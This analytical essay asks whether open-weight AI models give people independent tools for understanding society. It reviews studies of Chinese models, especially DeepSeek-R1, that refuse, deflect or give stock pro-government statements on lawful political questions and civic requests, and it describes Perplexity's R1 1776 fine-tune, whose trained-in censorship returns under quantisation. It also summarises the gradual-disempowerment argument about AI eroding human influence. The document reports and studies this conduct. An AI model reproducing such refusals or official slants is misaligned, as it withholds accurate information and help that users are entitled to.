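# Whether open-weight AI models give people independent tools for understanding society

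## What open-weight models are and why they are said to free users from providers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are published for anyone to download, run and modify. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that write text in reply to text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to their largest models, which they keep on computers they control. Meta, France's Mistral, and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba have published models for download.

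One political argument for open-weight models is that citizens, journalists and researchers can use them to understand their society without depending on the company that built them. Critics answer that the models still come from large firms or states, that few developers disclose their training data, and that a model keeps the tendencies its developer trained into it wherever it runs. Judging between these views requires knowing what a person receives when they download a model.

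### How a model comes to answer as it does

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they determine how the model answers. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights.

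Training begins with random weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer has the model predict each next word in a very large collection of text and adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts and styles of argument, along with any slant or gaps in the collection. The model can now continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer therefore trains it on examples of good answers, or scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Much of a model's manner comes from this stage, including what it refuses to discuss.

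Anyone who has a model's weights can make a derivative model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A city archive, for example, might fine-tune a model on its old minutes so that it handles local jargon. In distillation, a developer collects the answers of one model, often a large one, and trains another to reproduce them. This doesn't require access to the first model's weights, and the second model may pick up the first's habits along with its skills.

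All these stages adjust the same weights. The downloaded file contains no record of which weights came from a newspaper archive and which from an instruction to avoid a subject, so anyone who downloads a model gets the results of all its training together.

### Degrees of release

Developers can vary how much they release, so *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes release as a gradient rather than as either open or closed.

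| Degree of release | What the public receives | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Service only | Answers from a computer that the developer controls | Weights, code and data, and the power to change the model |
| Open weights | The weights, usually with software to run them | The training data, often the training code |
| Open source, by the definition of October 2024 | Weights, complete code and detailed information about the data | Some of the data itself |
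| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and settings | Nothing that a repeat of the training would need, apart from the computers |

The definition in the third row comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that also maintains the usual definition of open-source software. It asks for four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. A developer who wants the label must publish the weights, the complete source code for training and running the system, and "Data Information", meaning enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". That detail must include:

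- a complete description of all the training data, even data that the developer cannot share, covering its origin, scope and characteristics and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it;
- a list of all publicly available training data and where to obtain it;
- a list of all training data that third parties can supply and where to obtain it, including for a fee.

This requires developers to provide information about the data but not the data itself, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) observed. The Initiative's own commentary is somewhat stricter than the definition's text. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions, sorts training data into four classes and requires developers to share only the class that anyone may lawfully copy and pass on. For data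 that others can inspect online or buy, developers need only give full details of where to get it. For data that nobody may share, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough.

The Initiative defends the compromise by arguing that requiring all the data would shut open-source AI out of fields like medicine and confine it to a tiny niche. Opponents of the compromise reply that without all the data, nobody can fully reproduce a model, and transparency and security suffer. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo, Pythia and three others passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok failed.

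Everyday usage is much looser. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* (2026) calls DeepSeek's releases "fully open-source". However, Smith, Patel and colleagues note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) that the company published the weights and training methods of its R1 model but did not disclose the training data. Readers who see "open-source AI" in a newspaper should probably assume only that the weights are open.

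### Sorting the public record

Sensemaking is the work of gathering, sorting and interpreting evidence to understand what is happening in a society. Suppose a civic group obtains eight thousand documents from its city: council minutes, contracts with software suppliers, job descriptions, and letters refusing people a flat. The group wants to know who now decides housing applications. It might be an official, a contractor, or a program whose output an official signs without reading.

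Volunteers would need many months to read eight thousand documents. Instead, they write down their categories and have a language model identify the decision in each document, the person or system that made it, and the sentence that proves it. They compare the model's answers with a sample they labeled by hand, then count the results by year and argue about what the counts mean.

Researchers already work this way. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched about 21 million full-text articles for the names of AI models to find out which ones scientists rely on. Because scientists may have mentioned a model without using it, he labelled 150 passages by hand and checked an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against them. He then had DeepSeek label 1,500 more passages, which he used to train a smaller classifier for the whole collection. DeepSeek's labels for whether scientists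 had used the model they named scored 0.94 on F1 against the hand-made ones. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of correct cases that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.

Hand-labelling makes such work trustworthy, but it can miss errors confined to one subject, which matters more in politics than in bibliography. A sample of 150 documents will expose a model that misreads one in ten. But if the model errs only on a sensitive subject that appears in one document in a hundred, the sample will contain only one or two cases, and the volunteers may well attribute them to chance.

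### Why people might fail to notice a loss of influence

The housing example comes from a larger worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without machines suddenly seizing power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes and staffs its offices, courts and police with citizens cannot ignore them altogether. Once AI does most of the work, that need disappears, and the deliberate steering weakens with it. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue as a precedent, since governments with little need of their taxpayers tend to be less answerable to them.

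Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would see this coming and stop it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, so a loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others, and people may not easily recognise the harm in advance. They propose measuring, for instance, what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, or what part AI plays in legal processes and policymaking. The civic group with its housing files is doing this on a small scale. But they add that for many of these systems, nobody has an outside reference point to measure against.

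Using AI to take the measurement adds difficulties. Automated decisions may grow too complex for people to review, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that any review that does happen may depend on still more AI. If the group's model had learned in training to describe automated decisions as routine assistance to officials, it would count too few of them. The group could not tell from the low count alone whether the model was biased or few decisions were automated.

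People may also stop checking what AI tools tell them. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) suggests, by analogy with research on AI in design work, that good early results make users think well of the tool, and that its speed then tempts them to adopt its output. *Design Guidance Towards Addressing Over-Reliance on AI in Sensemaking* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in groups, which may passively follow explicit instructions from a badly designed system. It proposes a display that shows members where they differ, so that they start arguing again. Neither paper measures the effect in civic work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants and found some users who treated the assistant as an authority and others who apparently followed its scripts for personal decisions word for word. These signs became more common over time in the feedback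 data it examined, but it could not determine why.

Holding a model's weights does not prevent over-reliance. A volunteer can trust a model on her own laptop as blindly as one in a company's data centre, and perhaps more so if she thinks of it as hers.

Gradual disempowerment is a contested argument about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, the displacement of people may stop partway too. It would still be worth asking who decides on housing in a particular city, since officials can hand decisions to software that already exists.

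### The claim of independence

If AI is to help people watch how power moves, it seems unwise to rent that AI from one of the companies gaining the power. Open-weight models look like the way out. Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows, where "provider" means a developer that also hosts its own model, that is, runs it for users:

1. A provider exerts control over its users through its service. It can change the model, record what they ask and cut them off.
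2. A provider cannot change, monitor or withdraw weights that a user has downloaded and runs on the user's own computer.
3. Therefore a user who runs downloaded weights is independent of the provider.

There is decent evidence that providers have this control and that it bothers people. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied posts from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. One member complained that unannounced updates to a company's service had broken their working routine. Another used a language model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words private. Many wanted to escape the providers' content filters. These members are enthusiasts and don't represent the general public, but researchers who aren't hobbyists report similar problems. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines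 for Language Tasks* warns psychologists that companies may alter or retire the models their experiments depend on, and the article on health equity mentions providers that block whole countries.

The argument's claims about downloaded weights also hold, provided the user keeps a copy and runs it. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends that scientists consider open weights because others can rerun the model later, but cautions that an exact repeat may also depend on the software, settings and hardware. It adds that several companies host open models for people without expensive machines. This is convenient, but the user again depends on a host, which can log questions or stop offering the model. The user can at least switch to another host with the same weights.

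This conclusion follows only if the provider's influence ends with the service, which is an unstated assumption. Running the model offline stops the provider from changing it later, but the weights already reflect the developer's choices about which texts to include, which answers to reward and which subjects to avoid. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), which on the whole finds real benefits in open release, acknowledges that the models still contain key decisions and datasets that influence whatever people build on them. Smith and colleagues call this value-encoding power, and cite reports that DeepSeek's model would not talk about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

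### Advocates and critics

This hope predates the current models. *The Internet as Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2020 article, proposed AI companions that would guide people through online information, and said they must be open source because only then could users understand, control and change them. The argument was based on ordinary software, where a programmer can read the source code and see what the program does. But nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights and find the rule by which it rates a source as reliable.

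Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the most prominent case for open-weight models in a July 2024 open letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and hoped to erode its rivals' lead by giving away a powerful model. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was an equally vocal advocate. Yet Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* pointed out in October 2024 that Meta routinely declined to say how it had selected the data for its Llama models. Members of r/LocalLLaMA knew about the commercial motives and did not much mind, so long as the models kept coming. That attitude seems sensible for people using a model they have already downloaded, but less so for those who depend on future releases.

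More recently, government, companies and researchers have supported open-weight models, mostly with narrower claims. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan treated openness as a strategic priority. In July 2026, more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, citing competition and innovation. The 2026 health equity article argues that these models widen access because institutions anywhere can run and modify them if they have the computing power. Dunivin writes that published weights let people archive a model, test it independently, run it locally and adapt it, but warns against confusing any of this with open science.

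The best-known critique is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker. They argue that talk of "open" AI is often imprecise, borrows ideas from free software that do not fit AI systems, and draws attention away from how few companies can build and deploy large models. According to Lee and colleagues, the three hold that even "maximally open" releases leave research and development undemocratic, because it still requires data-centre computing. Other critics speak of "openwashing", in which a company gains goodwill by marketing a model as open while withholding the parts outsiders would need to examine or rebuild it.

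*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) compares large AI systems to nuclear power, which only powerful institutions can run. It argues that offering mid-size models for people to run themselves changes nothing, because the other things needed to make a model are always missing. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) compares open-weight models to free operating systems, which have existed for decades without ending the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google.

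Advocates and critics are partly addressing different questions. The critics are mostly right about who can make large models. But the civic group only needs to sort its documents, and a copy on its own machine will keep doing that whatever Meta or Alibaba decides next, so the claim that this "changes nothing" is too strong. Advocates, however, too readily conclude that users are free of a model's maker because they are allowed to modify the model.

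Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) offer a way to keep these apart. According to *When Openness Fails* (2025), which builds on their work, people define openness by the properties of a release (the weights are available, the licence is permissive), by the actions it allows (use, study, modification, sharing) or by the effects they hope for, such as autonomy. Openness can fail at either join. A licence may permit modification that hardly anyone has the computers to carry out, and people may modify a model freely without becoming more autonomous. Independence is a hoped-for effect, so a release notice cannot establish it. One has to look at particular models and particular uses, and ask of each:

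1. Who can alter or withdraw the tool? For weights on the user's own machine the answer is the user alone. For the same weights on a rented server, it includes the host.
2. Whose choices shape its answers? The developer's, to begin with, but a derivative or distilled model may also carry the choices of whoever built the model behind it, and any model may reflect the people who wrote the texts it learned from.
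3. Who can check it? Anyone with the weights can test the model's behaviour and examine its internals. Tracing an answer back to its source takes the training data too, which the developers of a few models such as OLMo and Apertus have opened to the public.
4. Who decides whether a successor appears? A downloaded model does not vanish, but it ages. One that finished training in 2026 will know nothing of the laws and scandals of 2028 except what its users feed it, and training a replacement from the beginning costs far more than a civic group can pay.

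## Political refusals that remain when DeepSeek-R1 runs on a user's own computer

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it roughly matched the best American model of that kind at a fraction of the price. DeepSeek's chat app became the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, and Fortune (2025) reported that many people outside China were encountering Chinese censorship for the first time. Unlike users of a closed model, they could download R1 and run it without DeepSeek, which seemed to offer a way around the censorship. Running R1 this way avoids any filters in DeepSeek's app, but any censorship trained into the weights remains.

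A model's political refusals can come from filters or from training. Filters are separate programs that a host can run alongside the model to check the user's question or the model's answer and block whatever they recognise as forbidden. A developer can also train the model itself to avoid a subject, which makes the avoidance part of the weights. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained behaviour but not the host's filters. Here, "political refusal" means declining to answer, deflecting the question, or giving an official stock phrase instead of an answer.

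### Filters around a chat service

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, reports March 2025 tests of five Chinese chat services: Baidu's, DeepSeek's, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek's service was running V3, the company's general-purpose model. The team wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls and asked every service each question five times in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers to see both what the servers sent and what the screen showed.

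Researchers found filters at several points. Some blocked the question before the model wrote anything, some acted around a web search, and some cut off the answer as it arrived. When the team asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the model wrote a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, and the server sent it to the browser, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. A filter had removed the answer after Qwen's weights allowed it.

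Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Blocks on questions were very consistent, but only about one in twelve of the queries that had an answer blocked had it blocked in all five runs. That makes sense, because a model words its answer differently each time and the filter reacts to the words. According to Ablove and colleagues, the downloadable versions of these models lack such filters.

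The companies need filters because they answer to a regulator for every reply, and training alone is unreliable. The researchers asked Qwen five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, had lost his post. Four answers cited his dismissal and the reports of an extramarital affair, while the other described a normal rotation of officials.

Some refusals in the study came from the models themselves. DeepSeek's service responded 36 times with "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", followed by a description of itself as helpful and harmless. The researchers saw no sign of a block in the traffic, so they attributed the sentence to training and treated it as a side issue. But the same sentence appeared word for word in tests of the R1 weights.

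### What R1's weights contain

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, wanted a large set of questions that R1 censors and other models answer. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party would not do. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them too, because many asked for something harmful that happened to concern China. So the researchers built their own set in four steps:

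1. They took 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, an independent news organisation, had archived. From these they derived 96 categories of sensitive topic, such as particular people and events.
2. They gathered questions on these topics. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 of them, and the rest came from two collections of Twitter and Reddit posts with about 85 million items each.
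3. They put the questions to three American models and threw out any that at least one model flagged as unsafe.
4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only the ones it censored.

This left about 10,030 prompts in English. R1 normally writes out its reasoning in a marked section before it answers, but it left that section empty for these prompts. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock statement favourable to China. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it declared that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and welcomed future reunification under the Communist Party. In the other 2.7% it refused outright, for instance when asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square.

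The empty reasoning section suggests that the model was trained to skip reasoning on these subjects. A model that leaned towards official views only because it had read a lot of official prose would probably still reason its way to them, as R1 does on other subjects. The researchers think DeepSeek's design choices during training probably produced the behaviour. The weights cannot show who made those choices or why.

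R1 censors all 10,030 prompts in the set because the last step in building it removed those R1 answered. The set therefore can't be used to measure how often R1 censors questions overall. That would require knowing how many questions R1 answered normally, and some agreement on which questions people typically ask.

About 1,030 of the 1,164 prompts that GPT-4o wrote appear in the final set, making up 10.3% of it, so R1 censored almost nine in ten of them. In a separate test without the final selection, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and gave R1 all 2,880. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate was two in three, for the Great Leap Forward. Anyone who asks R1 directly about these subjects will probably get a political refusal. But the subjects come from a list of things that Chinese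 censors suppress, so the test doesn't show how R1 handles other subjects, such as pension reform in France.

The researchers then gave the 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, which had contributed to R1's training, and ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud, outside DeepSeek's own chat service. V3 gave an official formula in 12.92% of cases and an explicit refusal in 0.48%. Part of the gap between the models arises because the prompts were chosen for R1's failures, so almost any other model would look better on them. I doubt that selection explains most of the gap, given how much R1 censored in the test of 2,880 questions. DeepSeek probably strengthened the censorship when it turned its general model into a reasoning model.

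Naseh and colleagues also ran the downloaded weights of QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model from Alibaba, and found only 13 clear refusals among the same 10,030 prompts. The model was much stricter in Alibaba's own web chat. Downloading QwQ therefore let users avoid most of the censorship, unlike downloading R1. Access to the weights also let the researchers see how the download differed from the web chat. They could test the weights as often as they liked, whereas they described the web chat's extra layer as a black box.

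R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, but DeepSeek also distilled it into six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. None of these models censored its answers to more than 0.30% of the same 10,030 prompts. Many people who tried "DeepSeek at home" in early 2025 were probably running one of them, and could easily have concluded that the censorship existed only in the app.

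The most encouraging result for the civic group with its eight thousand documents is that the researchers saw no censorship when R1 summarised and translated the archived Chinese articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. R1's refusals seem to depend on being asked a direct question, so a group that only wants summaries may never encounter them. I would not rely on this too heavily. R1 can leave an awkward fact out of a summary without refusing the task, and sorting documents soon involves direct questions, such as whether a letter shows that an official broke the law.

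When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. They suggest that training may have focused on some languages more than others. Two people who ask the same copy the same question in different languages could get different impressions of what it will discuss.

R1 may still have the information it refuses to give. The researchers obtained full answers to 97.86% of the prompts by bypassing the refusals. It therefore made sense for the American company Perplexity to try to remove the refusals through further training, in a derivative model called R1 1776. Without such work, DeepSeek's choices still shape what R1 says about Taiwan, even on a private computer.

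### The rules behind the behaviour

Chinese law gives developers a strong reason to suppress certain answers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

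Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the state leaves most of the enforcement to companies. Social media companies in China have long policed their own platforms under the same arrangement, supervised by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can fine them or shut them down. Under the Measures, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Administration before launch. The Administration counted 238 completed filings in 2024. Between April and July 2025, it ran a campaign against AI misuse and afterwards reported that companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

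The Measures call for companies to prevent illegal content by screening it and by retraining their models. Screening affects only the service, but retraining changes the weights, so it also affects anyone who downloads them, including people whom Chinese law does not cover.

Under a 2024 technical standard known as the Basic Requirements, a service must refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. The second target stops companies from complying by simply refusing anything that sounds political. They need a model that can separate forbidden questions from permitted ones fairly precisely, which a list of banned words does badly. The 5% ceiling might also make a stock official answer more attractive than a flat refusal, though that is conjecture.

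None of this proves that the rules caused R1's behaviour. DeepSeek may have acted out of its own caution, and some official phrasing could come from state media in the training data. Researchers have compared Chinese models with models from elsewhere to investigate the cause.

### Comparing models by country of origin

In a 2026 PNAS Nexus study, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Four models were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The other five were versions of Llama and GPT. The researchers generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations to limit the effect of any one unusual reply.

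In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No other model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

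Such a gap could have innocent explanations, since Chinese companies may train on different texts, serve different customers or have fewer computers. To test these, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. If Chinese-language texts were responsible, switching languages should have made a large difference. Models did refuse more in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than where the model came from. Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, and there the gap between Chinese and other models shrank considerably. A model that was weaker or refused more in general should have done badly on those questions too.

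I find this fairly persuasive evidence that something specifically political is going on, but weaker evidence that regulation is responsible. The paper notes that its study is observational and does not establish a causal link. ChatGLM refused far less than the other Chinese models, which could be because the version tested predates the Measures, but its academic origins could explain this just as well.

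The study also measures something slightly different from the R1 tests, because it counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". R1 usually answers a sensitive question with a confident paragraph of official prose, which that rule would generally miss. The rule would have caught little more than the 2.7% of R1's 10,030 replies that were explicit refusals, so a low refusal rate is poor evidence that a model answers freely. The separate accuracy score catches some of the replies the rule misses, but only those that leave out the key facts altogether.

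*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the problems of comparing companies by comparing each model with itself. The researchers wrote requests from an ordinary citizen about 18 policy topics, such as a new minimum wage, and set each request in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. They changed only the place names and the name of the government. A request might concern Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. All the activities were lawful and peaceful.

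The team tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two small open-weight models, one from each country. These are the shares of English requests that each group explicitly refused:

| Setting of the request | Chinese models | American models | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
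| China | 86.1% | 22.9% | 36.8% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% | 22.2% |

The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution cannot explain why the Chinese models refused many more of the ones about China. In one case, Kimi offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

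The researchers also varied what the citizen wanted to do. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help organising other people and 32.6% of requests for help with research and writing alone. Even when the organising was in support of the government, they refused 53.7% of requests. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often let criticism stand but removed posts that might bring people together.

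The models went further than those censors. Averaged over all three settings, they refused about 42% of requests to research and write something opposed to a government policy, although these requests involved no organising. Of the kinds of request tested, this is the closest to what a civic group does. Three of the four Chinese models could tell criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify requests, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical ones as non-mobilising, so they were not refusing criticism because they mistook it for a call to protest.

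The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. But the models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, hedging heavily or recommending official channels without quite refusing. Counting these deflections as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, though it remained smaller than in English.

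Liu and colleagues state that this does not show an effect of regulation either. Their design can show that a model treats China differently, but not how it came to do so. American models did the same on a smaller scale, which suggests that at least part of the effect has sources other than regulation. The researchers also made a conventional comparison between countries, testing whether Chinese models were especially prone to refuse harmful political requests as opposed to other harmful ones. They found a difference of 18.4 percentage points, but it was not robust. When they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models in every possible way, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a difference at least as large. The difference also vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

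The study has a more basic limitation for anyone thinking of downloading a model, because it doesn't separate refusals caused by a platform's filters from refusals caused by the model's weights. The researchers counted a refusal when Alibaba's platform returned an error saying that a data inspection had failed, and Ablove and colleagues had identified an error of the same name as a sign of Qwen's filters. Some of the refusals behind the 86.1% figure may therefore disappear when the model runs on a user's own computer. The two small open-weight models also refused more requests about China, which may mean that part of the effect comes from the weights, but the published average combines a Chinese model with an American one. R1dacted remains the better evidence on which refusals remain after a download, though nearly all the models it tested come from DeepSeek.

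### Newer Chinese models

R1 is now old by the field's standards, and not all of its successors behave like it. In October 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a comparison of Chinese, American and other systems. Ozerov asked the models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages and scored their answers from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean", meaning agreement with Chinese official positions, a favourable view of the Chinese government or support for its authority.

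Knowing that a model is Chinese no longer helps a user much in predicting its political answers. Some Chinese models readily criticised Beijing. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and began listing documented abuses. DeepSeek's latest model still often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but many endorsed official Chinese positions, which some non-Chinese models also occasionally repeated.

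This finding can be reconciled with the high refusal rates that Liu and colleagues reported, because the two studies asked for different things. Ozerov mostly wanted answers to questions, while Liu's team wanted help with political activity, and a model can readily describe a protest movement yet decline to draft its leaflets. Ozerov's scale also rates how favourable an answer is from what he calls a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so a reader in Jakarta or Nairobi might put the zero point elsewhere.

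Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that it was working for a US company generally reduced its lean towards China. Running Chinese models inside coding-agent software, which lets a model carry out tasks in several steps, typically reduced it too.

When Ozerov made models answer only yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and models more often reasoned about what answer the test expected. The civic group will want similarly short, uniform answers when it sorts thousands of documents, so a model's behaviour in conversation may not predict how it fills in the group's table. Ozerov also found that some models used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China in routine tasks that did not ask about its status. OpenAI's most recent image model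 did this too. Asking a model about Tiananmen before adopting it would reveal neither problem. A group would learn more by testing the model on a sample of its own documents, in the language and answer format it means to use, with enough politically awkward ones to reveal a pattern.

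## Perplexity's attempt to remove censorship from DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning

In mid-February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released R1, the AI search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, so people could run the model without depending on either company.

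Users of a closed model who dislike a political refusal can only complain to the provider. Perplexity fine-tuned R1 without asking DeepSeek for anything. Open weights give people control over how a model handles political topics only if this kind of fine-tuning works.

### How Perplexity retrained R1

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describe the work in similar terms:

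1. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors.
2. Perplexity built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise these topics in several languages.
3. The classifier picked out about 40,000 user prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes them as prompts that it marked as sensitive, while The Decoder adds that they had previously drawn censored answers.
4. Perplexity gathered factual answers to the prompts, along with the reasoning that led to each answer.
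5. It fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and answers, using Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software, according to eWeek.

The reasoning in step 4 matters because R1 usually skipped reasoning on these subjects. The new examples taught it to reason about Taiwan as it would about anything else. Perplexity said good answers were among the hardest things to find, and The Decoder notes that the company did not disclose exactly where it got them.

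Perplexity then tested the retrained model against others on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. People and language models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also ran standard tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics to check that the retraining had not damaged R1's other abilities, and reported that the new model performed about as well as the original. *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

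eWeek describes one of the company's before-and-after examples. Asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 made no financial prediction and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis that included possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks. For anyone trying to understand the question, that is plainly a better answer.

All these results come from Perplexity, which chose the topics, assembled the political test and arranged the judging. Others have restated them. For example, R1dacted, a paper by Naseh and colleagues, repeats Perplexity's claim that R1 1776 keeps R1's abilities while removing its censorship. Outsiders can easily rerun the mathematics tests, which are public benchmarks. The political result needed independent testing more, because the company had a product to promote.

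### What outside testers found

China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tried the free version of R1 1776 that Perplexity hosted. In English, the model answered most contentious questions about China with more nuance than R1. In Chinese, its answers had hardly changed. It still stated that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China "since ancient times" and dismissed reports of human rights abuses in Xinjiang as false accusations by foreign forces. The article's examples show that the fine-tuning did not remove all of the censorship, but the article gives no count of how often it failed.

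A user named iliang reported something similar on the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights. The user asked the model in Chinese whether Taiwan was a country and posted the full reply in *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*. This time the model wrote out its reasoning, which included a plan to avoid words such as "president" that might imply recognition of Taiwan, and to be unbiased while also conforming to the Chinese government's position. Its answer then stated that position.

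Another user replied that the answer contained nothing obviously wrong and quoted three joint statements by the United States and China. But in those statements the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan, whereas the model's answer presented that position as fact. The post describes one user's conversation and does not show which copy of the model produced the answer or how often the model answers this way.

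Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative independent test, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which Perplexity had made from one of DeepSeek's distilled Llama models. They wrote a program that drew possible forbidden topics from the model itself, rather than from a fixed list of questions, and then tested each topic with six requests. A topic counted as refused if the model refused at least three.

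They ran this on two copies of the same model. One stored each weight in 16 bits. The other had been quantised, meaning its weights were rounded to fit in 8 bits each, which cut the memory needed from about 140 gigabytes to 70. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the 16-bit copy did not refuse at all, although people generally expect quantisation to leave a model's behaviour much the same. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit copy gave no reasoning and replied with an apology that it could not answer, in the same words as DeepSeek's models. The 16-bit copy described the protests and the crackdown.

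Perplexity's fine-tuning had suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes many weights very slightly, and rounding can cancel enough of those changes to bring the old behaviour back. The experiment does not establish this mechanism, but it shows that one copy passing a test is little evidence of how another copy with the same name will behave.

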